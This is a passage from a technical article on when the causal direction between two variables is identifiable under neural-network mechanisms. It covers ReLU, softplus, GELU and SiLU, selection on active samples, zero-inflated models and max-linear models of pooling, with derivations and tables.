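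Softplus is the only one of the four with an inverse, and with the wrong distributions it makes direction impossible to identify. The Gumbel example in the previous section shows this if cause and effect change places. With A and B the same independent exponential variables as there, let the cause be X = log(B/A) and the noise −log(A + B). Then softplus(X) = log(1 + B/A) = log(A + B) − log A, and

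Y = softplus(X) − log(A + B) = −log A.

Since X = log B − log A, it is also true that

X = Y + log B,

and log B is independent of Y. The reverse model is a straight line with independent noise, so both directions pass. This is case IV of the five exceptions.

Corollary 10 is correct for GELU and SiLU, but it gives little indication of how easy the direction is to detect. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) studies the family z·σ(βz), which includes SiLU at β = 1. Since z·σ(βz) = (1/β)·SiLU(βz), the lowest point is at −1.28/β and has depth 0.28/β. The corollary covers every positive β, but with β = 0.1 the lowest point is at −12.8, far below any value a standard normal X takes in practice. Between −3 and 3 the function stays within 0.23 of the straight line z/2, so if X and the noise are both Gaussian, a test would need a very large sample. With β = 100 the dip is only 0.003 deep,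 and ordinary noise hides it completely. The function is then almost identical to ReLU, for which the direction can be found without any dip.

### A direct proof for ReLU

That last claim needs a proof, since the corollary does not supply one. The following derivation takes X and E to be independent and standard normal, with Y = ReLU(X) + E. Write φ for the standard normal density. Given Y = y, the density of X is proportional to

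- φ(x)·φ(y) for x ≤ 0;
- φ(x)·φ(y − x) for x > 0.

Suppose first that y is very negative. For positive x, the ratio φ(y − x)/φ(y) equals e^(xy − x²/2), which is at most e^(xy). The total weight on negative x is φ(y)/2, and φ(x) is never more than φ(0) ≈ 0.40. The odds that X is positive are therefore at most

2 × 0.40 × ∫₀^∞ e^(−|y|x) dx = 0.80/|y|,

which goes to 0 as y falls. What remains is φ(x) restricted to negative x, a half-normal distribution. Its mean is −√(2/π) ≈ −0.80 and its variance is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. It is strongly skewed, with a sharp edge at 0 and a tail to the left.

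Now suppose that y is very large. Completing the square for positive x gives

φ(x)·φ(y − x) = (1/2π)·e^(−y²/4)·e^(−(x − y/2)²).

The last factor has the shape of a normal density with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. As y grows, its total weight approaches e^(−y²/4)/(2√π), while negative x has weight φ(y)/2 = e^(−y²/2)/(2√(2π)). The ratio of the negative-x weight to that limiting weight is e^(−y²/4)/√2, which goes to 0. So the distribution of X given y approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/2.

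In a reverse additive-noise model, the distribution of X given Y would have the same shape for every Y. No such model fits, because one shape cannot approach both a skewed half-normal with variance 0.36 and a symmetric normal with variance 0.5.

Values this extreme are rare in real samples, but the shape also changes a lot at ordinary values. For any y, the weights on negative and positive x are φ(y)/2 and e^(−y²/4)·Φ(y/√2)/(2√π). The standard formulas for a normal distribution truncated at 0 then give the means and variances below.

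| Y | Probability that X is negative | Mean of X | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit far below 0 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.36 |
| −2 | 0.77 | −0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.59 | −0.23 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.59 |
| Limit far above 0 | 0 | Y/2 | 0.50 |

The variance of X given Y nearly doubles between Y = −2 and Y = 2. At Y = 2, X could be positive, or it could be negative with a large noise term, so its possible values are widely spread.

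A second argument uses the kink in ReLU. At x = 0, the slope of the log density of X given Y = y is 0 from the left and y from the right, so for every y other than 0 the density has one kink, at X = 0. Under a reverse additive-noise model, these densities would be shifted copies of each other, and the kink would move with the shift. Because the kink is always at 0, the shift would have to be the same for every Y, which would make X independent of Y, and it is not. The same argument rules out a reverse post-nonlinear model with a smooth outer function, because undoing that function would move the kink to the same new place for all values of Y. The kink that keeps ReLU outside Corollary 10 is therefore enough on its own to identify the direction in this example.

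*CAFE* (2026), a paper on counterfactual prediction, has proofs of both types for other mechanisms. One proof uses a standard normal cause, a tanh mechanism and noise with such heavy tails that an extreme effect gives almost no information about the cause. As the effect becomes more extreme, the distribution of the cause given the effect therefore approaches a standard normal. A reverse additive-noise model would then require that distribution to be normal with variance 1 for every value of the effect, and it is not. Another proof uses a linear mechanism with Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak at 0. That peak determines the only possible reverse function, and the residual from that function is correlated with the effect.

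### A test for non-invertible mechanisms

Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Causal Network Learning with Non-Invertible Functional Relationships*, built a direction test on Corollary 10. They wanted to avoid general independence tests such as HSIC, which they consider hard to carry out, and to gain power by looking only for non-invertible mechanisms.

For the direction X → Y, the analyst splits the data at one value of X and fits a separate straight line to Y on each side, choosing the split that gives the smallest squared error. The score is the average of the squared correlations between X and Y on the two sides, weighted by number of observations. The analyst repeats this with X and Y swapped and divides the larger score by the smaller. If the mechanism is invertible, both directions should fit about equally well, so the ratio should be near 1.

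To judge how far above 1 the ratio must be, Wang and Zhou construct data in which the mechanism is invertible. They take the better-fitting direction and shift one of its two pieces up or down until the fitted lines share no Y values. They resample these altered data many times and compute the ratio each time. Unless the original ratio is unusually high compared with the resampled ratios, they leave the edge undirected. In their illustration, the resampled ratios lie between 1 and 1.2, while the original ratio is 3.02. On 100 simulated data sets with invertible mechanisms, this bootstrap version wrongly chose a direction in about 5% of cases at the 5% level. A faster version, based on a normal approximation, did so in about 2%.

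The opening example shows why the test works well on quadratic mechanisms. With Y = X² + E and a split at X = 0, the variance of X on each side is 0.363 and the variance of Y is 2 + 1 = 3. The covariance has size E|X|³ − E|X|·E(X²) = 1.596 − 0.798 = 0.798, so the squared correlation on each side is

0.798²/(0.363 × 3) ≈ 0.58.

In the reverse direction, X has mean 0 for every value of Y, so the correlation is 0 in both pieces wherever the split falls. The ratio increases without limit as the sample grows.

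For graphs with many variables, Wang and Zhou first run a standard algorithm, either PC or CCDr (which searches for the graph with the best penalised likelihood). They then use their test to orient edges the algorithm left undirected and to look for edges it missed. They simulated data on six networks from a public repository, with Gaussian noise and 1,000 observations per data set. The share of arrows with quadratic mechanisms ranged from none to all. On average, the extra step raised the number of correct arrows by 15.2% over PC and 20.8% over CCDr. These runs used the normal approximation instead of the bootstrap.

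Some of that gain probably comes from finding arrows rather than determining their direction. The version of PC in these simulations tests dependence through partial correlations, and when X is symmetric around 0, its correlation with X² is zero. PC can therefore miss a purely quadratic arrow, which any method that fits two lines is better able to detect. The accuracy of PC and CCDr fell sharply as the share of nonlinear arrows rose.

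Wang and Zhou also compared their methods with RESIT, the algorithm of Peters and colleagues. RESIT regresses each variable on all the others and finds the one whose residual depends least on them. It places that variable last in the causal order, removes it and repeats with the rest, then deletes superfluous arrows. The test used an eight-variable network and four types of mechanism: quadratic, cosine, cubic with a quadratic term, and a sum of tanh, cosine and square. The combined methods were clearly more accurate than RESIT when at most 60% of the arrows were nonlinear, and about as accurate at 80% or more. They took 10 to 12 seconds on average, while RESIT took 35. However, Wang and Zhou scored RESIT's output against the full true graph and their own against a version in which some arrows could properly remain undirected.

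None of the four types of mechanism resembles ReLU. Wang and Zhou write that a non-invertible function "by definition is not monotonic". For continuous functions, this is true only if "monotonic" means always rising or always falling. ReLU never falls, but it is flat for negative inputs, so it has no inverse. Their biological motivation is a mechanism with this shape, in which one gene has no effect on another until the first gene's expression passes a threshold, and a strong positive effect after that.

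The test has almost no power on data like these. With a standard normal X and Y = ReLU(X) + E, the left piece is flat at 0 and the right piece rises from 0, so the two fitted lines already cover different values of Y. The test therefore barely slides them, and the "invertible" data are almost the same as the original data. The observed ratio falls near the middle of the distribution meant to represent invertible mechanisms, which gives a p-value of around one half. A larger sample does not help, because the altered data are still nearly a copy of the original. The fit is also weak, with a squared correlation of 0 on the left and 0.363/1.363 ≈ 0.27 on the right. The average is 0.13, compared with 0.58 for the quadratic. The test should do little better with GELU and SiLU, because their dips are shallow compared with noise of this size.

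The failure comes from the test, since the spread of X clearly changes with Y in the data. A general test of whether the residual is independent of the predictor can use that change. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach*, a later paper by Zhou and Stella Huang, drops the two-piece fit and the restriction to non-invertible functions, and instead compares the likelihoods of the two directions. It also criticises the earlier method for lacking a proof that it recovers the true graph. Huang and Zhou's proof for the new method assumes mechanisms with three derivatives, so it does not cover ReLU either.

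## When rectification comes after the noise

The results of the previous section depend on the noise entering after the ReLU. Now let it enter before:

Y = ReLU(aX + E),

with X and E independent. The ReLU is now the outer function, and because it has no inverse, the theorem of Zhang and Hyvärinen does not apply. The derivations below take X and E to be standard normal and a = 1 unless they state otherwise.

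### Both directions fail when the analyst keeps every sample

Given X = x, Y is 0 with probability Φ(−x), which is 0.98 at x = −2, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.02 at x = 2. No additive-noise model from X to Y fits this, because in such a model X can change the value at which this probability is concentrated but not the amount of probability there. Adding an invertible outer function does not help, since it too can only change the value. Mooij and colleagues define identifiability through the joint density of the two variables, which does not exist here because half of the probability lies on the line Y = 0.

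The reverse direction fails too. For a positive y, the ReLU has changed nothing and Y = X + E, so X is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, as completing the square showed in the previous section. For Y = 0, the only information is that X + E ≤ 0. Write S = X + E and D = X − E, which are independent normal variables with variance 2, so that X = (S + D)/2. Given S ≤ 0, S has a half-normal distribution with variance 2(1 − 2/π), and therefore

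Var(X | Y = 0) = [2(1 − 2/π) + 2]/4 = 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68.

A shifted copy of a normal distribution with variance 0.50 cannot have variance 0.68, so no additive-noise model from Y to X fits.

An analyst who tests both directions would rightly reach no conclusion. But Prakash and colleagues found that existing software often only measures the dependence between the residual and the presumed cause in each direction, then reports the direction with the smaller value. One such measure is mutual information, which is 0 only for independent variables. In the true direction it is infinite, because the residual is an exact function of X in the half of the samples where Y = 0. In the reverse direction, if the fitted function can jump at Y = 0, the residual's distribution differs only slightly between inactive and active samples. For two equally common normal distributions whose variances have ratio r,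 the mutual information is about (ln r)²/16, which is 0.006 for r = 0.68/0.50. An estimate from a finite sample would not be infinite, but software that has to choose a direction would probably still choose the wrong one.

### Dropping the zeros reverses the arrow

Because the zeros spoil both fits, an analyst may want to drop them and keep only the active samples (Y > 0), especially with sparse autoencoder latents, which are mostly 0.

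Dropping the samples with Y = 0 does not change the distribution of X at any positive y. It is still normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so in the remaining data

X = Y/2 + R,

where R is normal with variance 1/2 and independent of Y. The false arrow fits exactly.

In the true direction, a sample with X = x remains only if E > −x. The noise in the remaining samples therefore has a truncated normal distribution. With λ(x) = φ(x)/Φ(x), the standard formulas give it mean λ(x) and variance

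1 − λ(x)·(λ(x) + x).

| X | Share of samples that are active | Mean of Y when active | Variance of the residual when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.89 |

The residual clearly depends on X, and the test can detect this without rare values. The condition X < 0 < X + E holds in a 45° wedge of the plane of X and E, so it has probability 1/8. A sample is active with probability 1/2, so a quarter of active samples have a negative X.

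With enough data, the test accepts Y → X and rejects X → Y. This pattern normally counts as a clear finding, and a larger sample makes it clearer. Tests that can return no verdict do not prevent this mistake, because the result does not look inconclusive.

The reversal holds for any nonzero weight a, not just a = 1, and for any constant b inside the ReLU. Given a positive y, X is normal with mean a(y − b)/(1 + a²) and variance 1/(1 + a²), so the false arrow still fits exactly. The reversal also holds for SiLU and GELU. Both are positive only for positive inputs and increase there, so a positive activation determines the pre-activation, and the false arrow fits as a curve instead of a line.

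This result depends on normality. If X and E are uniform between −1 and 1, then among active samples, X given Y = y is uniform between y − 1 and 1, with variance (2 − y)²/12, and E given X = x is uniform between −x and 1, with variance (1 + x)²/12. Both variances change, so the test rejects both directions. However, weighted sums of many inputs are often close to normal, so the false arrow could still pass at ordinary sample sizes.

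### Selection on the effect

The reversal is an instance of selection bias. In *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Functional Causal Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues study data in which a sample's chance of inclusion depends only on the effect. Cause and noise are independent in the full population, but both contribute to the effect, so selecting on the effect makes them dependent. In the example, a sample with low X can be active only if E is high.

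Selection that depends only on the cause leaves the distribution of the effect given the cause unchanged. The reverse model does so well because it treats Y as the cause, so it still holds when only positive values of Y are kept. In the true model Y is the effect, so the same selection changes the distribution of Y given its cause and the model no longer holds.

Zhang and colleagues write the density of the selected data as β(y)·p(x, y), where β(y) is a weight for each value of the effect. They show that an ordinary additive-noise model can still fit the true direction only if β is an exponential function of y or, when the noise is Gaussian, the exponential of a quadratic. Keeping only active samples gives β = 2 for positive y and 0 otherwise, which has neither form. Their proof uses the logarithm of β, so it does not strictly cover a weight of 0, but the table above leads to the same conclusion.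 Gradual selection can also cause this problem. In their supplement, data from Y = X + E enter the sample with probability 1 − |Y|/1.4, and the estimated noise again visibly depends on X.

One remedy is to include the selection in the model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the direction of a post-nonlinear model is then identifiable outside four special cases. Unfortunately, the first case is a linear mechanism with Gaussian noise, whatever the distribution of the cause, provided its density is positive everywhere. The density of the selected data shows why:

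β(y)·p(x)·φ(y − x) ∝ [β(y)·e^(−y²/2)] · [p(x)·e^(−x²/2)] · e^(xy).

Only the last factor links x and y, and it is symmetric in them. A model in which Y causes X, with its own selection on X, can match the other two factors. Even when the direction is known, the slope of the function remains undetermined if the noise is Gaussian, because a different selection weight can compensate for a different slope.

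These results assume that the analyst doesn't know the selection rule and never sees the excluded samples, but someone analyzing a network knows the rule and has those samples as zeros. A test that fits Y = ReLU(f(X) + E) to all samples would accept the true direction, while the reverse additive-noise model fails because 0.68 differs from 0.50. So rectification can help identify a causal direction that would be unidentifiable from the Gaussian pair X and X + E.

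This works only if the ReLU is part of the mechanism, not just applied when the data are recorded. Suppose a hidden variable Y*, normal with variance 2, causes X through X = Y*/2 + R, and the analyst records ReLU(Y*). The pair (X, Y*) has the same joint distribution as (X, X + E), so the recorded data have the same distribution as before, even though Y* now causes X. To rule this out, the analyst has to know that Y* affects everything downstream only through the ReLU, and an analyst who knows the architecture that well already knows which unit comes first.

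### Pre-activations or activations

The same network can fall on either side of this divide, depending on what the analyst records. Take two units in successive layers, with

a₁ = ReLU(z₁), z₂ = a₁ + E, a₂ = ReLU(z₂).

E stands for the contributions of other units. Let E and z₁ be independent standard normal variables, although a real unit's other inputs generally do not meet this condition. The table gives the results of an additive-noise test on all samples.

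| Recorded for the earlier unit | Recorded for the later unit | Does the true direction fit? | Does the reverse fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation z₁ | Pre-activation z₂ | Yes | No | Correct arrow |
| Activation a₁ | Pre-activation z₂ | Yes | No | Correct arrow |
| Pre-activation z₁ | Activation a₂ | No | No | No conclusion |
| Activation a₁ | Activation a₂ | No | No | No conclusion |

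The first row is the case from the previous section. In the second row, z₂ = a₁ + E is an ordinary linear model with a non-Gaussian cause, and the reverse direction fails because a₁ is less often 0 when z₂ is high. In the last two rows, the true direction fails because the probability that a₂ = 0 depends on the earlier unit. The reverse direction also fails, in the third row because the shape of z₁'s distribution depends on a₂, and in the fourth because the probability that a₁ = 0 depends on a₂.

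The outcome depends only on whether the later unit is recorded before or after its rectification. A pre-activation is a sum of inputs that are already rectified, while an activation is that sum after rectification. Latents in ReLU-type sparse autoencoders are also rectified sums, so they belong with activations. Feature graphs usually have activations or latents as nodes, which is the unfavourable case. An analyst could instead record the weighted sum inside the autoencoder, but would lose the sparsity that makes latents attractive as nodes.

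Restricting the fourth row to samples in which both units are active does not produce the exact reversal. The variance of a₁ given a₂ rises from 0.18 when a₂ is near 0 to 0.50 when a₂ is large, so the false direction fails the test as well. An exact reversal requires a cause that can take both signs and enters the later unit's sum linearly. The residual stream's value along a direction meets these conditions. If an analyst compares that value with a latent computed from the stream, and keeps only inputs on which the latent is active, a test of causal direction may well indicate that the latent causes the stream.

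### Models built for an excess of zeros

Single-cell gene-expression data also contain many zeros, and statisticians have developed causal models for such data. A hurdle model separately describes whether a variable is zero and what value it takes if it isn't. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) uses a hurdle model in which a variable is nonzero with probability p and, when nonzero, is normally distributed with mean μ and constant variance. Both μ and the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are polynomials in the values of the variable's direct causes and in indicators of whether each cause is zero.

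Yu and colleagues prove that the exact DAG, not just its equivalence class, is identifiable under these models. The main condition is that the log odds include, for each direct cause, at least one term that depends only on that cause's value. For two or three variables, they prove identifiability under a weaker condition and conjecture that it holds for more. In simulations with five and nine variables, an exhaustive search almost always found the exact graph from large samples when the fitted polynomials had the right form. Fitting linear polynomials to data from a quadratic model made recovery less reliable, especially for a nine-variable lattice.

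Zero-inflated Poisson models are for counts. Taskin, Choi and Chang (2026), in *ZIO*, use one in which a variable X has

P(X = 0) = η + (1 − η)·e^(−λ),

and positive counts follow the Poisson distribution with rate λ, scaled by 1 − η. A zero can therefore come from the extra probability η or from the Poisson distribution itself. The log odds of η and the logarithm of λ are both linear in the direct causes. Earlier work had shown that the exact graph is identifiable. Taskin and colleagues add a faster search over causal orders and prove that, as the sample grows, a correct order scores higher than any incorrect one. Their theorem assumes that the data come from this model and that the search finds the best set of causes for each order, which their software only approximates. Ni notes that the identifiability results also require causal sufficiency and variables that can take more than two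 values.

A rectified unit is not automatically a variable of either kind. Its activations are continuous, so the Poisson model does not apply. It differs from the hurdle model in three ways, all visible in the example Y = ReLU(X + E):

- The log odds of being active are log(Φ(x)/Φ(−x)), which is not a polynomial in x.
- The variance of the active values runs from 0.11 at x = −2 to 0.89 at x = 2, when it should be constant.
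- Active values are never negative. At x = 0, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance (0.80 and 0.36) would put about 9% of them below zero.

Yu and colleagues could ignore the last problem in their gene data because the nonzero values were far from zero, with a mean of 18.53, a standard deviation of 1.91 and a minimum of 7.89. Active ReLU units, by contrast, often take values just above zero.

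When the model is wrong in both directions, a likelihood score favours the direction in which the model fits less badly. The table shows the average log-likelihood per observation in each direction for the example. A normal variable with fitted variance v contributes −½ ln(2πe·v). We assume the polynomials are flexible enough to match the true probabilities and means.

| Part of the model | X → Y | Y → X |
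|---|---|---|
| X | −1.419 (variance 1) | −1.156 (given Y; average variance 0.591) |
| Whether Y is zero | −0.500 (given X) | −0.693 |
| Size of Y when active, in half of the samples | −0.546 (given X; average variance 0.519) | −0.630 (variance 0.727) |
| Total | −2.465 | −2.479 |

The −0.500 is the average of p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) when p = Φ(X), which is uniform between 0 and 1. The −0.693 is −ln 2. The variance 0.591 is the average of 0.682 and 0.5, and 0.727 is the variance of a half-normal variable, 2(1 − 2/π). The 0.519 comes from averaging the variance formula numerically over the active samples. The true causal direction scores 0.014 higher per observation. No theorem guarantees this result, and other distributions could reverse it.

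*Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of zeros that comes closer to a ReLU. It distinguishes a gene's true expression level from the recorded value, which is sometimes 0 because the measurement failed. In one example, every expression level below a threshold is recorded as 0. With the threshold at 0, this is a ReLU, but the arrows in the graph connect the true levels and the zeros affect only the recorded values, whereas later units in a neural network receive the rectified value.

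This difference affects tests of conditional independence. If the true levels of three genes form a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, a recorded zero for Z₂ can correspond to many true levels, so Z₁ and Z₃ remain dependent given that zero. Dai and colleagues prove that deleting samples in which a conditioning variable is 0 is enough to correct the test. In a network where Z₃ depends on Z₂ only through ReLU(Z₂), a zero fully determines Z₂'s effect on Z₃, so the deletion is unnecessary.

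The method makes no assumption about the form of the mechanisms, and deletion did better than using all samples in 64 of 90 combinations of data set and algorithm. But it identifies only an equivalence class, so it cannot determine the causal direction between two variables considered alone. It also needs enough samples in which all the conditioning variables are nonzero. If three latents were each active on 1% of inputs, independently, all three would be active on only one input in a million.

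## Max pooling and average pooling

Pooling discards information by merging several inputs, unlike a ReLU, which discards information about a single input. In an example from *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), max pooling reduces a 6 × 4 grid of activations to a 3 × 2 grid. The usual tests of causal direction fail on max pooling and can even give the reverse direction. Average pooling is linear, and LiNGAM can recover its direction if the inputs are independent, but they seldom are inside a network.

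### The larger of two inputs

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let Y = max(X₁, X₂), and suppose that an analyst records only X₁ and Y. Given X₁ = x, the other input is smaller with probability x, and then Y equals x. Otherwise Y is uniform between x and 1. The mean and variance are therefore

E(Y | x) = x·x + (1 − x)·(1 + x)/2 = (1 + x²)/2,

Var(Y | x) = x·x² + (1 − x³)/3 − (1 + x²)²/4.

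The variance falls from 0.083 at x = 0 to 0.026 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1. The residual therefore depends on X₁, so an additive-noise test rejects the true direction. As with a rectified output, adding an invertible outer function does not help, because Y equals X₁ with probability x and an invertible function cannot change that probability.

In the reverse direction, each input is equally likely to be the larger. Given Y = y, X₁ therefore equals y half the time and is otherwise uniform between 0 and y. In other words,

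X₁ = Y·R,

where R is 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the value of Y. An additive-noise test on the raw values rejects this direction too, since the spread of X₁ grows with Y. After a logarithm, however, log X₁ = log Y + log R, and the false arrow fits exactly. A post-nonlinear test searches for just such transformations, so with enough data it should accept Y → X₁ and reject X₁ → Y.

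The reversal does not depend on the window size or on the inputs being uniform. With k independent inputs, R is 1 with probability 1/k. If the inputs share some other continuous distribution, replacing each value with its quantile in that distribution makes them uniform.

The one remaining asymmetry is that Y is never below X₁ and equals it half the time, so a scatter plot of Y against X₁ has many points exactly on the diagonal and none below it.

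### Recursive max-linear models

A class of models from the statistics of extreme events makes use of this boundary. Gissibl and Klüppelberg (2015), in *Max-linear models on directed acyclic graphs*, introduced recursive max-linear models to describe how large risks spread through a network. Each variable is the largest of its weighted direct causes and its own noise term:

Xᵢ = max(cₖᵢXₖ for every direct cause k, Zᵢ).

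The weights are positive, and the noise terms are independent, have continuous distributions, and can take any positive value. Max pooling with one recorded input has this form, with a weight of 1 and the unrecorded inputs as noise. The uniform inputs above cannot exceed 1, but this does not affect the argument about ratios below.

The weight of a path is the product of its edge weights. If j lies upstream of i, let b be the largest weight of any path from j to i. Then Xᵢ is always at least bXⱼ, and it equals bXⱼ with positive probability. Gissibl, Klüppelberg and Lauritzen (2019), in *Identifiability and estimation of recursive max-linear models*, describe how the ratio of two variables behaves for each way the two can be related in the graph.

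| Position in the graph | Range of Xᵢ/Xⱼ | Does any value recur exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| j upstream of i | From b upwards, without limit | Yes, including the smallest, b |
| i upstream of j | From 0 up to a largest value | Yes, including the largest |
| Neither, but a common cause exists | All positive numbers | Yes |
| Neither, and no common cause exists | All positive numbers | No |

The distribution of the data therefore determines every b, and so which variables are upstream of which. Gissibl and colleagues also recover the distributions of the noise terms. The data generally don't determine the graph, because several graphs can have the same heaviest paths. The smallest of these graphs has an arrow only where that arrow is the single heaviest path between its two ends. Every other compatible graph adds arrows from a variable to something already downstream of it, and an added arrow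 can have any weight up to the b for that pair. Unlike in the Gaussian chain X → Y → W, the data determine the direction here, but not which effects are direct.

To estimate the graph from a sample, Gissibl and colleagues compute Xᵢ/Xⱼ for every observation and conclude that j is upstream if the smallest value occurs at least twice. The chance of an error shrinks exponentially with sample size. For a pooling window of k inputs, Y/X₁ takes its smallest value, 1, with probability p = 1/k, and the chance of fewer than two ties in n observations is

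(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This drops below 5% at 8 observations for two inputs and at 41 for a 3 × 3 window. No max-linear model can have the arrow Y → X₁, since X₁/Y comes arbitrarily close to 0.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the mechanism is a maximum. The same data also fit X₁ = Y·R, in which Y is the cause. If the mechanism is a minimum, B = min(A, Z), then A/B is never below 1 and often equals 1, so the rule would name B as the cause of A although A causes B.

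Within its own class, the method can distinguish an arrow from a common cause, which is hard for ordinary direction tests. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes overlapping pooling windows, which can share an input. Take Y₁ = max(X₁, X₂) and Y₂ = max(X₂, X₃), with three independent inputs from one distribution. The two outputs are equal when X₂ is the largest input, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, either can be larger. Their ratio has no positive lower bound, so the rule correctly draws no arrow between Y₁ and Y₂, even if X₂ is unrecorded. For unrecorded variables in general, the method in *Heavy-tailed max-linear structural equation models in networks with hidden nodes* (Krali, Davison and Klüppelberg, 2023) detects hidden common causes only in certain cases.

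An analyst who knows the order of computation needs less information to recover the graph. Gissibl, Klüppelberg and Otto (2017), in *Tail dependence of recursive max-linear models with regularly varying noise variables*, use one number per pair of variables: the probability that one is extreme given that the other is. This number is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself show which variable causes the other. If the causal order is known and the noise is suitably heavy-tailed, the numbers for all pairs determine the smallest graph.

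### Edges hidden by a dominating path

Three variables are enough to hide an arrow. Let X₁ = Z₁ and

X₂ = max(0.9X₁, Z₂), X₃ = max(0.5X₁, 0.8X₂, Z₃).

Since X₂ is at least 0.9X₁, 0.8X₂ is at least 0.72X₁, which always exceeds 0.5X₁. The direct arrow from X₁ to X₃ therefore never determines X₃, and deleting it or giving it any other weight up to 0.72 would not change the observations. If its weight were 0.9, the smallest value of X₃/X₁ would be 0.9 instead of 0.72, and the arrow would be detectable in the data.

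The hidden arrow is still real. An experimenter who holds X₂ at 0 obtains X₃ = max(0.5X₁, Z₃), and X₁ now affects X₃ directly.

In the undisturbed data, X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂ despite the arrow between them, so causal faithfulness fails. In a linear model, coefficients would have to cancel exactly for this to happen, but here it happens for every direct weight up to 0.72. *A PC Algorithm for Max-Linear Bayesian Networks* (Améndola, Hollering and Nowell, 2025) counts how many arrows disappear in random weighted graphs. With 20 variables and at most two direct causes each, the graphs averaged 20.36 arrows, of which 19.74 remained in the smallest equivalent graph. With 15 variables and up to five direct causes each, only 19.61 of 28.30 remained.

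The PC algorithm can also reverse an arrow that it keeps. Suppose that X₁ affects X₄ through both X₂ and X₃, and that the route through X₃ is heavier. X₁ and X₄ are then independent given X₃ alone. Because X₂ was not needed to separate them, PC treats it as a collider and draws X₄ → X₂, the reverse of the true arrow. Améndola, Hollering and Nowell correct this by testing larger conditioning sets, but their algorithm assumes perfect knowledge of the independences. It is hard to use on real data, mainly because there is no standard independence test for max-linear models.

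Overlapping windows produce another independence that the graph does not imply, which Améndola, Klüppelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Independence in Max-linear Bayesian Networks*, prove for any weights. In the example above, X₁ and X₃ are independent given both outputs:

- If Y₁ = Y₂, then X₂ has that value, and X₁ and X₃ vary independently below it.
- If Y₁ < Y₂, then X₂ is at most Y₁, so X₃ must equal Y₂. A constant is independent of everything.
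- If Y₁ > Y₂, the same argument makes X₁ constant.

With average pooling, by contrast, the two outputs would determine the difference X₁ − X₃ = 2(Y₁ − Y₂) exactly.

### Ties, noise and zeros

Gissibl and colleagues suggest looking for clustered values in real measurements, since they do not expect exact ties. Buck and Klüppelberg (2020), in *Recursive max-linear models with propagating noise*, multiply each variable by a random factor of at least 1. The smallest graph is still identifiable under this noise, and dominated arrows are still hidden. Adams, Ferry and Yoshida (2025), in *Inference for max-linear Bayesian networks with noise*, allow errors that raise or lower values, for a graph that is already known. They find that estimating the weight of an arrow takes a large sample if the arrow rarely determines the value of its target.

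*The tropical geometry of causal inference for extremes* (Tran, 2022) describes QTree, an algorithm that reconstructs river networks from extreme flows, assuming that the network is a tree. QTree looks for an unusual concentration of log ratios near the low end of their range. Tran hopes that the same principle could help in fitting deep ReLU networks to noisy data, but gives no method.

Max pooling copies one input exactly, so zeros are a bigger problem inside a network than measurement noise. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) notes that pooling windows after a ReLU contain many zeros. If two units are independently active on 10% of inputs each, both are 0 on 81% of inputs, so a tie at 0 is not evidence of an arrow between them. The analyst has to discard these ties and ignore a smallest ratio of 0. The model also covers only the pooling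 step, because the next layer usually forms weighted sums, often with negative weights.

### Average pooling

Tran points out that if the larger of two noise terms is y, then one of them must equal y, whereas we can infer little about either from their sum. Tests of causal direction through average pooling therefore have to rely on the shape of the distributions, as LiNGAM does.

Let Y be the average of k independent inputs with equal variance σ², and suppose that the analyst records only X₁ and Y. Then

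Y = X₁/k + E, E = (X₂ + … + Xₖ)/k,

and E is independent of X₁. If the inputs are non-Gaussian, LiNGAM identifies X₁ → Y. But X₁/k has variance σ²/k² and Y has variance σ²/k, so X₁ supplies only 1/k of the variance: a quarter in a 2 × 2 window and a ninth in a 3 × 3 window.

The evidence against the reverse arrow weakens as the window grows. The covariance of X₁ and Y is σ²/k, the same as the variance of Y, so the reverse slope is 1 and the residual is R = X₁ − Y. A simple measure of the dependence between two uncorrelated variables A and B is

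d = Cov(A², B²)/(Var A · Var B),

which is 0 if they are independent. Let A and B be sums of independent variables Vᵢ with mean 0, variances σᵢ² and weights aᵢ and bᵢ. Multiplying out A²B² and using the fact that A and B are uncorrelated gives

Cov(A², B²) = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ²(E(Vᵢ⁴) − 3σᵢ⁴).

For uniform variables E(Vᵢ⁴) = 1.8σᵢ⁴, so each bracket is −1.2σᵢ⁴. In R, X₁ has weight (k − 1)/k and every other input has weight −1/k. In Y, all weights are 1/k. The sum of aᵢ²bᵢ² is therefore

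(k − 1)²/k⁴ + (k − 1)/k⁴ = (k − 1)/k³.

Since Var R · Var Y = σ⁴(k − 1)/k², d = −1.2/k, which is −0.60 for two inputs and −0.13 for nine. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the number of observations needed to detect d grows roughly as k².

Real pooling windows cover neighbouring positions, whose values tend to be correlated. Suppose that each of nine inputs is Xᵢ = S + Uᵢ, where S is a shared component, such as the brightness of an image patch, and all ten terms are independent and uniform with mean 0 and variance 1. Writing Ū for the average of the Uᵢ, we have Y = S + Ū. The reverse slope is again 1, since Cov(X₁, Y) = Var Y = 10/9, and the reverse residual is U₁ − Ū. It shares only the small term Ū with Y. In the true direction the slope is (10/9)/2 = 5/9, and the residual is

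Y − (5/9)X₁ = (4/9)S − (4/9)U₁ + (U₂ + … + U₉)/9,

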